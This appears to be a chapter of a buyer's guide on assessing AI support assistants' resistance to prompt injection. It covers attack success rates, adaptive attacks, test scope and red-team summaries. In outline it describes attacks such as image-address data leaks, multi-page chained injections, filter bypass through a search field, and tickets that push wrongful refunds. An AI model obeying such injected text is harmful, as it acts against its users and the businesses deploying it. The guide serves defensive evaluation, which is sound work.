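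At the support desk, that group would include looking up a parcel by the order number in the retailer's own records. A refund is different because the reason for it is in the customer's ticket, so the label check would send every refund to an employee unless the retailer has a fixed rule that allows it.

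## What an attack success rate tells a buyer

Suppose the retailer asks how well the support-desk assistant resists prompt injection, and the vendor answers that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time. An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack scenarios, in which the attacker reaches their goal. Until the retailer knows how the tester measured the rate, it can't tell whether hardly anyone could attack the product successfully or whether anyone could by trying repeatedly for an afternoon.

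### What the tester counted

An attack success rate can vary greatly depending on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which the security company Gray Swan, supported by government AI institutes and several model developers, invited people to attack 13 models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 resisted best, and 0.5% of the roughly 12,000 attempts against it succeeded. But at least one attack on it succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35%.

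Both figures describe the same attacks. The rate per attempt measures how often a typical try works. The rate per scenario measures how many different tasks an attacker can hijack by persisting, here with an average of about 320 tries per scenario. A vendor that quotes only the rate per attempt makes its product look much safer than it is against persistent attackers.

The rate per attempt also depends on who is attacking. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the competition's results. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that about 2% of distinct submissions succeeded in two earlier public competitions. More failed attempts by beginners would have lowered that rate without making the models any safer.

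Testers also differ in what they count as a successful attack. In most of the Gray Swan scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often, in 8.5% of attempts. The model carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final answer met the scenario's requirements in only about half of those. The 16% figure is more relevant to a retailer worried about wrongful refunds, because the money is gone whether or not the assistant mentions it.

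Other tests can overcount successful attacks, because a model may write as if it had used a tool when it hasn't. For this reason, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) checked whether anything in the simulated environment changed. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that type commands into a computer, with one run for each combination of model, task and attack, and scored each run in two ways. A language model judged 19.6% of the attacks successful, while program checks for specific evidence, such as a changed file, counted 15.4%.

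Suppose a ticket causes the retailer's assistant to propose a refund to the wrong card, but the payment code blocks it. The model complied with the attack, but no harm followed. The retailer should ask how many attacks the model complied with and how many caused harm, because the difference shows how much the retailer is relying on the code.

### How the chance of success grows with repeated tries

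If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Success rate per try | Chance within 10 tries | Chance within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |

The formula applies only when every try has the same chance of success and no try affects the next. If those conditions hold, a success rate of 1% per try should give a buyer little reassurance, because an attacker can easily send 100 tickets.

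In practice, some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always succeeds in one of 100 scenarios and never in the other 99, its average success rate is 1% per try. After 100 tries at each scenario, the attacker will still have succeeded in only 1% of them, not the 63% expected if every try had an independent 1% chance of success.

Real results fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the tries had been independent, the rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. In the public competition, about 320 independent tries at 0.5% would have broken 80% of the scenarios, but participants broke 35%. The formula overstates how many scenarios an attacker can break when a few easy ones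 account for most of the successes. For the same reason, the average understates the danger in those easy scenarios, so a buyer needs to know whether its own use of the product is one of them.

The formula can also underestimate how fast the risk grows, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next try. The risk grows more slowly if the vendor notices the failures and blocks the sender. The retailer should therefore ask for rates measured at several numbers of tries, such as 1, 10 and 100, rather than calculate the rates for 10 and 100 tries from the rate for one.

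Even an identical attack doesn't always give the same result. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again on the same model at least half the time. So if a vendor reruns a successful attack once and it fails, that doesn't show the vendor has fixed the problem.

### What zero successes prove

A vendor may report that no attack succeeded. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

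1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If 20 tries produce no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is about 14%. It falls to 5% for 60 tries and 1% for 300. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of tries. If the true rate were at the bound, an attacker who made the same number of tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

In Anthropic's test of Claude Code's auto mode, for example, none of the 720 injection attempts succeeded, which puts an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate. But even without the classifier, Anthropic measured a success rate of 0.09%, and at that rate 720 attempts would produce no successes about half the time.

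The bound is too optimistic when the tries resemble one another. Suppose a tester writes 15 versions of each of 20 attacks, for 300 tries. If all versions of an attack tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides little more evidence than 20 tries would, and the bound is closer to 14% than to 1%. The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test, not to new kinds of attack.

Small samples also make it hard to compare products. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) calculate in *LongPIBench* that a rate measured on 100 test cases can be uncertain by nearly 10 percentage points in either direction. If one vendor reports 12% and another 18%, each from 100 cases, the difference could be due to chance.

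### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Many published success rates come from a fixed set of attacks that anyone can download. *AgentDojo* (2024), the test set also used to evaluate FIDES and Prudentia, began with 629 security test cases. Fixed sets are cheap and let researchers repeat each other's work, but a defence can score well just by recognising the wording of the known attacks.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used such attacks to test 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. Programs proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the most promising ones. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the 12, although most of the developers had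 originally reported rates near zero.

Two of these defences are common in products because they only require changes to the model's instructions. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could fail, not how much an attack would cost. Their results are therefore a worst case, and few people would use that much computing power to get a £30 refund.

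*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what an attacker with fewer resources can do. Its program's only feedback is whether each attack worked. It has no information about which defence is in place, and it gets six rounds of revision for each attack goal. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | How it works | One fixed attack | After six rounds of revision |
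|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Mostly restricts what the agent may do | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard's attack success rate of zero would have looked best in a vendor's report, but the adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than four times as often as against DRIFT. PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed so much harmless text that agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks.

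A low success rate for a fixed attack may be due to the model rather than the defence. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence installed, so any product added to that model would have appeared to work. A vendor should be able to give the rate both with and without its defence.

Ma and colleagues also found that attack success depends heavily on the user's request. With the PIGuard filter on GPT-4o-mini, the revised attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, but 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to the outside text, as in "do everything on this list". In the second case, the attacker can present the harmful action as ordinary content, so the filter has no suspicious instruction to find. A support assistant that handles whatever a ticket requests is close to this case. Three defences that restrict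 actions (DRIFT, Progent and ROPE) kept success at or below 11% for every kind of request.

### What a set of test attacks can miss

Even an adaptive attack usually has one fixed goal, and some goals are easier to reach than others. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests goals that stay close to the user's task. In the paper's example, a user asks for a workshop announcement based on planning notes. An injected instruction to print an unrelated word instead is easy to recognise as wrong, but an instruction to change the start time from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. produces an announcement that looks right.

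They prepared the attacks in advance and ran three per task against seven models, counting a task as broken if any of the three worked. They excluded errors that a model also made without an attack. Attacks with goals close to the task succeeded more often than attacks with unrelated goals on every model. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, succeeded on 3.2% of language tasks when the goal was unrelated, 36.7% when it was an incorrect version of the right answer, and 18.4% when it was a harmful one.

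The program that wrote these attacks had the user's request and a correct answer to work from, which is more information than most outsiders would have. At a support desk, though, an attacker can easily guess that someone will ask the assistant to answer the ticket. A ticket that makes the assistant quote the wrong returns deadline or refund slightly too much would be an attack of this kind.

Attack success rates also depend on the length of the test text. Liu and colleagues point out that most earlier tests use passages of at most a few hundred tokens, while real documents can run to tens of thousands. Attacks on a smaller Meta-SecAlign model had success rates near zero in the short tests, but one simple ready-made attack succeeded every time on a set of 100 long artificial research papers. A vendor that tested its feature on two-line tickets has learned little about how often attacks would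 succeed in a complaint with 40 earlier messages quoted below it.

More tries don't necessarily make up for a narrow choice of methods. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites Google's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An adaptive attacker with 150 tries broke 40% of scenarios, while an attacker limited to one technique broke 64% of them. The first attacker could also have used that technique, but its search didn't exploit it fully.

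### Results from the model developers

Model developers publish a system card with each major model. The card describes the model's abilities and the tests the developer ran. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds on the first try and within 15 tries.

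| Model | Developer | Within 1 try | Within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Not quoted | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | Not quoted | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | Not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Not quoted | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Not quoted | 20.8% |

Anthropic developed this test with Gray Swan and the British and American AI institutes. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the test uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaces an older one that Claude models had almost stopped failing. The attacks are strong, but Damianakis and Psounis note that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set from the public competition, so nobody revised them to beat Opus 5. The results for OpenAI's and Meta's models also come from a competitor's system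 card, although the involvement of outside partners in the test makes this less concerning.

Google's 40% for Gemini 3.8 Flash isn't comparable with Anthropic's 2%, because Google's attacker had ten times as many tries and could adapt. OpenAI's system cards are also hard to compare with Anthropic's. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* examined the cards for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the two companies used different measures. A buyer can compare models only when one tester has run the same attacks on each, with the same number of tries.

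Anthropic also reports that no attack on a browser agent running Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of all browser tasks, the upper bound on the share of tasks in which an attack succeeds would be 2.3%, for an attacker with the same number of tries per task as in Anthropic's test. Anthropic tested its own software, and another company's browser agent may lack the same protections.

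Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models than those in the table, and a vendor may still be using an older or smaller one. The retailer needs the result for the exact model and version that will read its tickets.

### Why a model's result does not carry over to a product

Anthropic's 2% for Opus 5 doesn't describe a vendor's product built on that model, though the vendor may quote it that way. The vendor has added its own instructions, tools, data and filters, and each of these can change the rate. In the *AutoDojo* tests, attacks on GPT-4o-mini with no defence succeeded 52.4% of the time after six rounds of revision. With Progent, which limits the agent to tool calls that the user's request needs, attacks on the same model succeeded 7.7% of the time after the same number of rounds. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the average rate on a set of especially vulnerable cases from 58.2%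 to 14.3% just by adding warnings to the model's instructions. They ran each attack once and didn't adapt it, so the warnings might not work as well against a persistent attacker.

The vendor's changes can also make a product more vulnerable than the model's test result suggests. The tests may have used short documents, while the product reads long ones. In the Gray Swan competition, 4.8% of attempts succeeded when agents used tools such as email and shop software, compared with 2.5% when they wrote code. If a vendor quotes a coding result for a support assistant, the figure is probably too low.

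Some weaknesses are outside the model, so testing the model alone won't find them. EchoLeak, for example, relied on a faulty link filter. Testers have begun to cover more of the product. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a new three-week Gray Swan contest with prizes for attacks on "production agent harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools and runs them. This contest comes closer than a model test to what a customer buys, but it still can't include the retailer's own settings and permissions.

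A real attacker may also do worse than the tests suggest. Participants in the competition could read the conversation their text would appear in and knew which tool call they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. An attacker who writes to the retailer knows less about the assistant, although they can learn from its replies.

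A model's result is still useful for judging the vendor's choice of model. A difference as large as that between 2% and 20% on the same test is unlikely to be chance, so a vendor that chose the weaker model should be able to explain what it gained and what it added to compensate. Small differences mean much less, partly because the models' ranking changes with the type of attack. In Gong and colleagues' results, the same seven models ranked differently when the attacks aimed for incorrect answers than when they aimed for harmful ones.

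The result also shows how much protection the product needs beyond the model. If attackers can break the model in one scenario out of five within 15 tries, the retailer should expect injected instructions to reach the assistant's tools regularly, where permissions and confirmations have to stop them.

### Are better models solving the problem?

The best models have improved. Attackers given 15 tries succeeded less than half as often against Anthropic's Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. Independent researchers have also found strong resistance, even to adaptive attacks. Damianakis and Psounis attacked Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with up to 529 tries per scenario and no added defence, and broke 6 of 97 scenarios. A single ready-made attack had already broken 4 of those, so hundreds of revised attempts added only 2. Three other adaptive attack programs did no better, although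 they had fewer tries. Damianakis and Psounis's method broke 43% of scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B, a model anyone can download.

This is better evidence than a 0% attack success rate reported by the developer, because the attackers could adapt and had no stake in the model. But Qwen3.6-35B also wrote the attacks, and a stronger model might have written better ones. No people took part, and Nasr and colleagues say expert humans still often succeed where automated attacks fail.

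Other results show that newer models aren't automatically safer. GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5 on Anthropic's test. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's success rate with its score on a difficult science exam and found a weak relationship that could easily have been chance. They conclude that resistance depends more on how a developer trains its models than on how capable the models are. Some developers seem to have put much more work into resistance than others. A vendor's promise to "upgrade to the latest model" therefore gives a buyer little assurance without a result for that model.

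The improvement may also cover fewer kinds of attack than the figures imply, since developers train against known ones. Gong and colleagues' results for Meta-SecAlign show that a model can resist the usual attacks and still accept a wrong answer that looks right. Choi and colleagues' results with false data suggest the same.

Better models make successful attacks rarer and harder, so a retailer should prefer a vendor that uses one. The value of a low success rate still depends on the action. If an attacker has a 2% chance of getting a £10 refund within 15 tries, the expected loss is 20p, which the retailer can treat as a cost of doing business. If the same attacker has a 2% chance of exporting every customer's tickets, the retailer would have to accept that a determined stranger might obtain all of them. The export should stay off, even if the vendor uses the most resistant model available.

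## What a penetration test and a red-team summary should cover

A good test result for the model doesn't show that the product is safe, so the retailer also needs a test of the assistant with the vendor's own tools, filters and settings. When the retailer asks for one, the vendor may send a penetration test, a red-team summary or a safety evaluation. Each covers different risks, and the assistant can do well in one that didn't test the most harmful actions it could take.

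### Three kinds of test

| Test | What the testers attack | How they work | What they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional web penetration test | The website, its servers, logins and database | They look for known types of flaw, such as SQL injection | Each flaw, its severity and the steps to reproduce it |
| Model safety evaluation | The language model, usually without the vendor's product around it | They send many prompts, often from a fixed set, and score the answers | Rates, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests |
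| Red-team exercise on an AI feature | The product as customers use it, with its data and tools | They choose a goal, such as a wrongful refund, and try any permitted route to it | Which goals they reached, how, and how often |

A buyer can easily mistake a safety evaluation for evidence about prompt injection, but its refusal rates concern jailbreaking.

The terms "penetration test" and "AI red teaming" don't reliably indicate what was tested. Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), a guide from a testing firm, uses both for the same exercise, while OWASP's *AI security testing* treats simulated attacks on the model as one part of red teaming. Some providers also sell little more than a collection of jailbreak prompts as red teaming, and OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* is meant to help buyers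 recognise this. The retailer should therefore judge a test by its scope rather than its title.

An assessment will probably need more than one kind of test, because attackers combine AI weaknesses with ordinary ones. *3 Vulnerabilities in Generative AI Systems and How Penetration Testing Can Help* (Rey, 2025) demonstrates an attack in which a planted document makes an assistant leak a conversation through an image address. The injection is an AI problem, but an ordinary web setting called a content security policy can block the leak by restricting where the page may load images from. OWASP recommends combining AI tests with conventional ones, and notes that a server connecting a model to its tools may be open to SQL injection.

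The vendor doesn't have to pay to test everything. If it uses a model from an established provider, Schellman says, that provider is responsible for securing its own service. The vendor remains responsible for its access keys, how it displays the model's answers, and logging. The retailer can read the model developer's published evaluation and ask the vendor for a conventional test and an AI test of the product. An AI feature that only writes product descriptions from the retailer's own catalogue needs much less testing.

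### What belongs in the scope

Schellman advises companies to identify the worst outcome an attack on their AI feature could have, then have testers try to cause it. It also says that most companies' first reason for a test is that somebody asked for a report. A vendor with only that reason has little to gain from a wide scope, so the retailer should check the scope against its own list.

| Part of the product | What testers should try at the support desk |
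|---|---|
| Entry points and user interfaces | Send text by email, web form and attachment, and through every chat or search box on the website and in the app |
| Actions | Try to trigger all seven, including any that are off by default |
| User roles | Repeat attacks with a customer, an employee and an administrator starting the task |
| Separation between customers | Try to read another shopper's tickets, and those of another company that uses the product |
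| Memory | Plant text in one session and look for its effects in later ones |
| Connected third-party tools | Make the courier's tracking service return an injected instruction |
| Outbound channels | Try to get data out through links, images, emails and shared records |
| Confirmation step | Check that code refuses an action without the required approval |
| Logging | Check that the log links each action to the text behind it, and that the assistant can't alter the log |

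OWASP advises sending test text along the same route as real outside text, with the production model, tools, permissions and filters in place. If testers paste their attacks straight into the model, they learn nothing about the vendor's filters. For a product that searches documents, testers should upload a document containing the attack the normal way, confirm that the product retrieves it, and then check whether the model acts on it. Otherwise they can't tell whether the model resisted the attack or never received it.

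Testers should also run checks that bypass the model. They can send tool calls directly to the code that controls access, which quickly reveals any limit that exists only in the model's instructions. They can also query the search index as different users. OWASP counts it as a failure if the index returns a passage the user has no right to read, even if the model does not use it. Because these checks test ordinary code, they usually give the same result each time, so a pass is firmer evidence than a low attack success rate.

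OWASP also recommends confirming that each control works in normal use before attacking it. Otherwise, testers could mistake a control that never worked for one that an attack had defeated. Long conversations need separate tests because a model that refuses at first may comply ten messages later. Where people approve actions, testers should examine how well reviewers judge those actions under pressure.

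### A shopping assistant with a less protected search field

SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports a case in which testing only one interface would have given a misleading result. In March 2026, Rein Security examined a large retailer's assistant, which helped shoppers find and compare products. The chat box had a filter that tried to keep conversations to shopping. The search field had weaker filtering, and Rein says it could use that field to get instructions past the chat's protection.

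The assistant could also fetch outside websites when it compared products, so an attacker could give it text through their own web page. Rein says it combined these weaknesses with others to discover the assistant's internal instructions and tools, and then to run code on the system behind it. Rein also found Google Maps access keys in the app's network traffic. It did all this through the public mobile app, without special access.

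A tester who examined only the chat box would have tested the best-protected way in. The attack success rate could have been low and accurate for the chat box, even though anyone with the app could attack through the search field instead. A tester who knew only about prompt injection might also have stopped before finding the code execution and the exposed keys, which conventional testing covers.

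Rein made these claims about a retailer it doesn't name, and used them to argue that companies should monitor what their agents do as well as filter the agents' inputs. SecurityInfoWatch doesn't include a response from the retailer. Rein says it reported the flaws on 13 March and that the retailer still hadn't fixed them on 16 July.

An outside tester may not find every text box that sends input to a model, so the vendor's developers should give the testers a complete list. For the support-desk product, the retailer could ask whether the search box in its help centre, or the one its employees use, sends text to the same assistant.

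### Checking the scope against OWASP's guides

A vendor's claim that its tests "follow OWASP" means little unless the vendor names the document, because OWASP publishes several that differ in purpose and detail.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is the closest to a checklist. It has 32 tests, including separate ones for indirect prompt injection, the limits on an agent's behaviour, the boundaries around plugins, and data leaving the system while it runs. None of the test titles mentions human approval or logging. A tester could examine both when testing an agent's limits, so the retailer should ask whether the tester did.

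OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) is broader and divides the work into the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour in use. A newer manual covers a whole exercise in eight phases, from planning to repairs. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, testers use one phase to check whether an attack can outlast a chat session by corrupting the agent's memory or tools. The last phase adds successful attacks to the tests developers run on later versions. The manual was open for public comment in July 2026, so its details may change.

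Compared with these documents, the retailer's list lacks one item, messages between agents. OWASP includes them in a penetration test because one agent can pass an attacker's instructions to another, as in the ServiceNow case. The retailer should add them if the vendor's product uses more than one agent.

### Checking the attacks against two taxonomies

A test can cover every entry point and still use only one kind of attack. Chang and colleagues classify prompt injections by nine properties, each with two categories.

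| Property | One category | The other category |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The product treats it as untrusted | The product treats it as trusted, like a colleague's email |
| Pieces | The whole attack is in one place | The attack needs text from several places |
| Visibility | A reviewer's screen shows the text | The screen hides it |
| Readability | A reviewer can understand it directly | It needs decoding or translation |
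| Condition | It applies at once | It waits for a certain request, user or event |
| Lasting change | None | It changes the agent's memory or settings |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Part of the same subject |
| Effect | It changes which actions run | It changes only content, such as an amount or a recipient |
| User's task | The attack disrupts it | The attack leaves it complete |

The nine properties allow 512 combinations (2⁹), more than a vendor can reasonably test in depth. Some won't apply to a given product. For example, an attack can't change memory or other lasting state if the assistant keeps none. The vendor should be able to state which of the remaining combinations its attacks covered.

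Chang and colleagues examined nine test sets that researchers commonly use and found that 13% of the possible pairs of categories appeared in none of them. They also used the table's properties to write variants of 40 office tasks from AgentDojo, and some variants succeeded where the original attacks had failed.

A real attack on Devin, a coding agent, used two web pages. The first led Devin to make its files available on a local server, and the second led it to open that server to the internet. A tester who planted one page at a time would have missed this. At the support desk, a ticket might make the assistant copy an outsider into its reply to a customer. The customer still gets an answer, so a tester has to check the recipients to notice anything wrong.

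Damianakis and Psounis sort attacks by how the text is written into six classes: changes to the instruction itself, imitation of a trusted format, disguised wording, persuasion, invented scenarios, and constraints on the model's response. Among 4,663 attack templates from existing test sets, 77% drew on only one or two of the six classes. In a public competition, people adapting their attacks to a live defence favoured classes that are underrepresented in the test sets. A vendor that tests only with attacks from a public set may therefore have missed what a persistent attacker would try.

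Neither taxonomy can replace the scope list. Damianakis and Psounis deliberately leave out how the text reaches the model and what the attacker wants. Rein's retailer could have tested all six classes in the chat box and never tested the search field.

A vendor could also make one weak attempt in every category and claim full coverage. *AI Red Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a red team whose tools don't match an organisation's real priorities can give it a false sense of security. If time is short, testers should focus on the routes to the most harmful actions, even if some categories go untested.

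### What the summary must state

Most buyers get a summary of a few pages. It should state:

- the versions of the product and the model, and the settings, including which filters and actions were on
- the dates of the test
- who the testers were, who paid them, and what other ties they have to the vendor
- what access they had, such as user accounts, logs or source code
- the attacker goals, with the number of attempts at each
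- whether the testers revised failed attacks, and how often
- what each successful attack achieved
- what the vendor fixed, and the result when the testers tried again
- what the testers left out, and why

A good result is better evidence of security if the testers could read the model's instructions and the logs than if they had only a public form. Testers with that access should find more weaknesses in a week than a stranger would.

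Testers can be more or less independent of the vendor. The vendor's own staff know the product best but have an interest in a good result, and an outside firm may hope for more work from the vendor. The retailer should also ask whether the testers or the vendor's marketing team wrote the summary.

A summary that doesn't list what was excluded is a bad sign, because no test covers everything. OWASP says testers should decide the minimum coverage before testing and report any untested area as a finding.

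The OWASP criteria for choosing a red-team provider also help a company judge someone else's results. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, good signs include results that others can reproduce and a human check of every serious finding. Warning signs include claims of complete coverage and tests that examine the model's answers but ignore its tool calls.

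### Two summaries for the support-desk assistant

Both of these summaries are invented. The first tells the retailer very little:

> Our security experts carried out a comprehensive red-team exercise on the AI assistant. They ran 5,000 attack prompts based on the OWASP Top 10, and the assistant blocked 99.6% of them. They found no critical issues and rated the overall risk as low. We have addressed all findings.

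The second supports a decision:

> Two testers from an outside firm tested the assistant in product version 8.3 from 7 to 18 September 2026. The vendor paid the firm, which does no other work for it. The assistant used model M-3 (August version) with default settings. All filters were on, refunds above £25 needed an employee's approval, and the ticket export was off. The testers had two test tenants, the model's instructions and the assistant's logs, but no source code. They attacked by email, web form and PDF attachment, and revised each failed attack up to ten times. They made 200 attempts at each of three goals, counting revisions. No attempt to read another customer's tickets succeeded, because code limited every search to the sender's own tickets. No attempt to get a refund above £25 without approval succeeded either. The model proposed such a refund in 31 attempts, and the payment code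 held all 31 for an employee. Six attempts to send employees' internal notes to an outside server succeeded, because the draft screen loaded an image from an address that the model had written. The vendor blocked outside images on 22 September. On 25 September, the testers ran the six successful attacks 20 times each and made 100 new attempts, and no notes left the product. The testers did not test memory, the courier's tracking tool, the mobile app or the employees' search box.

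The 99.6% in the first summary means that 20 of the 5,000 attacks succeeded, but the summary leaves out what those attacks did and what "blocked" means. The second summary shows the retailer that the model complied with 31 attempts to get a refund and that only the approval required by the payment code stopped them, so the retailer knows not to switch that approval off.

The testers may have entered all 5,000 of the first summary's prompts into a chat window, in which case they didn't test a ticket. The OWASP Top 10 lists risks but doesn't specify how to test for them. "Addressed" could mean that the vendor fixed a flaw, planned a fix or decided to accept the risk. The second summary gives the change, its date and the retest.

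The second summary contains worse news, but the retailer can act on it. It could buy the product and keep memory and the courier's tool turned off until the vendor has tested them. It could also hold back the mobile app and the employees' search box, or make testing them a condition of the purchase.

The second summary still has gaps. If most attacks failed and went through all ten revisions, the 200 attempts at a goal may include fewer than 20 distinct attacks. The testers also don't state whether an administrator ever started the task, or how many harmless tickets the filters blocked. OWASP recommends testing harmless input too, because a filter that blocks genuine complaints is of little use to a support desk.

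### Rating a finding that succeeds only sometimes

OWASP asks testers to report how often an attack succeeded instead of a single pass or fail, because the same injected instruction can work in one run and fail in the next. Someone still has to assign a severity based on that success rate.

The rating should start from the harm a successful attack would cause. For agents, OWASP looks at how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect lasts into later sessions or spreads to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. The tester can then consider what limits how many times an attacker can try.

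Suppose a malicious ticket causes the AI feature to change another customer's email address in one run out of 50. Tickets are free to send, and an attacker who sends 50 has about a 64% chance of taking over an account if the tries are independent. The finding should be rated nearly as high as an attack that works every time. If an attack instead put a wrong returns deadline in a draft at the same rate, the rating could be low, because the harm is small and an employee reads the draft first.

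Monitoring can justify a lower rating. OWASP lets testers consider whether an attack raises an alert and how quickly someone responds. For the email address, someone has to respond before the attacker resets the password. But OWASP gives a system little credit for resisting only some variations of an attack, since attackers can generate more with widely available tools.

If the tester's log shows that an action ran, the summary should keep the finding even when the vendor's engineers couldn't reproduce it. The vendor may want to close it, as it might with an ordinary bug, but 100 failed repeats show only that the action is uncommon, and OWASP warns against dismissing rare outcomes with a high impact. The summary should also give the numbers, for example one success in 101 runs.

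For a severe finding, the vendor should remove the action or block it in code. Better instructions to the model might only cut the attack's success rate to one run in 500, which an attacker can overcome by submitting more tickets.

### When the vendor withholds the full report

Vendors have good reasons to keep a full report private. It describes how to attack the product, sometimes through flaws the vendor hasn't fixed, so a leaked copy could endanger every customer. It may also contain details of internal systems or another customer's data, and the testing firm's contract may restrict who can read it. A vendor may also be embarrassed by the results. The retailer can't tell the vendor's motive from a refusal alone, but it can ask for a compromise.

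In a supervised reading, the retailer's security specialist signs a confidentiality agreement and reads the report on the vendor's screen or in a restricted online folder. They can take notes but can't copy the report. This is the best way to check the scope and the number of attempts, if the specialist knows what to look for. An hour is short for a long report, so they should start with the exclusions and the most serious findings.

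A letter from the tester requires less from both sides. In it, the testing firm confirms in its own name what it tested and when, how many findings it made at each severity, and which findings it retested. The vendor can't easily soften this, but such letters are often a single page and may cover only the conventional test. The retailer can ask the firm to add the attacker goals, the attempts at each, and what the test excluded.

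The vendor could also send a copy with the attack details blacked out, or arrange a call with the tester. A call helps with questions the document doesn't answer, such as why nobody tested memory.

The retailer needs to know what the attacks achieved and which parts of the product nobody tested. It doesn't need the wording of any attack, so the vendor can withhold that. If the vendor won't disclose the results and the gaps in testing in any form, the retailer should treat the assistant as untested and keep disabled any action it couldn't safely let a stranger trigger.

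## How a buyer can test whether actions run without confirmation

The retailer may read the vendor's red-team summary and still not know whether an employee has to approve a refund. A small security team can find out in a few days with a trial account, a spreadsheet and a web server it controls. Plain requests and harmless planted text reveal most of what a buyer can learn from outside about a confirmation step, so the team doesn't need skilled attackers.

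### Permission and a test tenant

These tests can look like an attack to a vendor's monitoring staff, so the buyer should get written permission before starting. The buyer also needs a test tenant, a separate customer account filled with invented data and used only for testing.

Many vendors publish terms for such tests. Zendesk's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers widely used support-desk software, lets customers and prospective customers test any instance they own. Testers must create several instances to check whether one account can reach another's data. Zendesk requires no separate authorisation but recommends avoiding Thursdays, when it usually updates the product and scanners may give false results. Microsoft encourages customers to create trial tenants and try to get past the restrictions on its AI systems, provided they stay within their own tenant. Salesforce wants tests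 to run on a Trial or Developer Edition whenever one is available.

Other vendors are stricter. Auth0, which sells login software, requires at least seven days' notice. Its *Submit a Penetration Test Request for Self-Service & Enterprise Subscription* asks for the dates, scope, tools, request rate, tenants and two contacts. Guidewire's *Rules of Engagement* require customers to get a test plan approved and to stop at once if Guidewire asks. Bill (2023) writes in *How Vulnerability Assessment and Penetration Testing (VAPT) is Done in ServiceNow*, a post on ServiceNow's user forum, that customers may run one penetration test a year. A later reply adds that the test must be on a sub-production instance (a copy that does no live work). Forum posts aren't contract terms, so a buyer should check the current policy. If the limit is one test a year, that test should include the AI feature.

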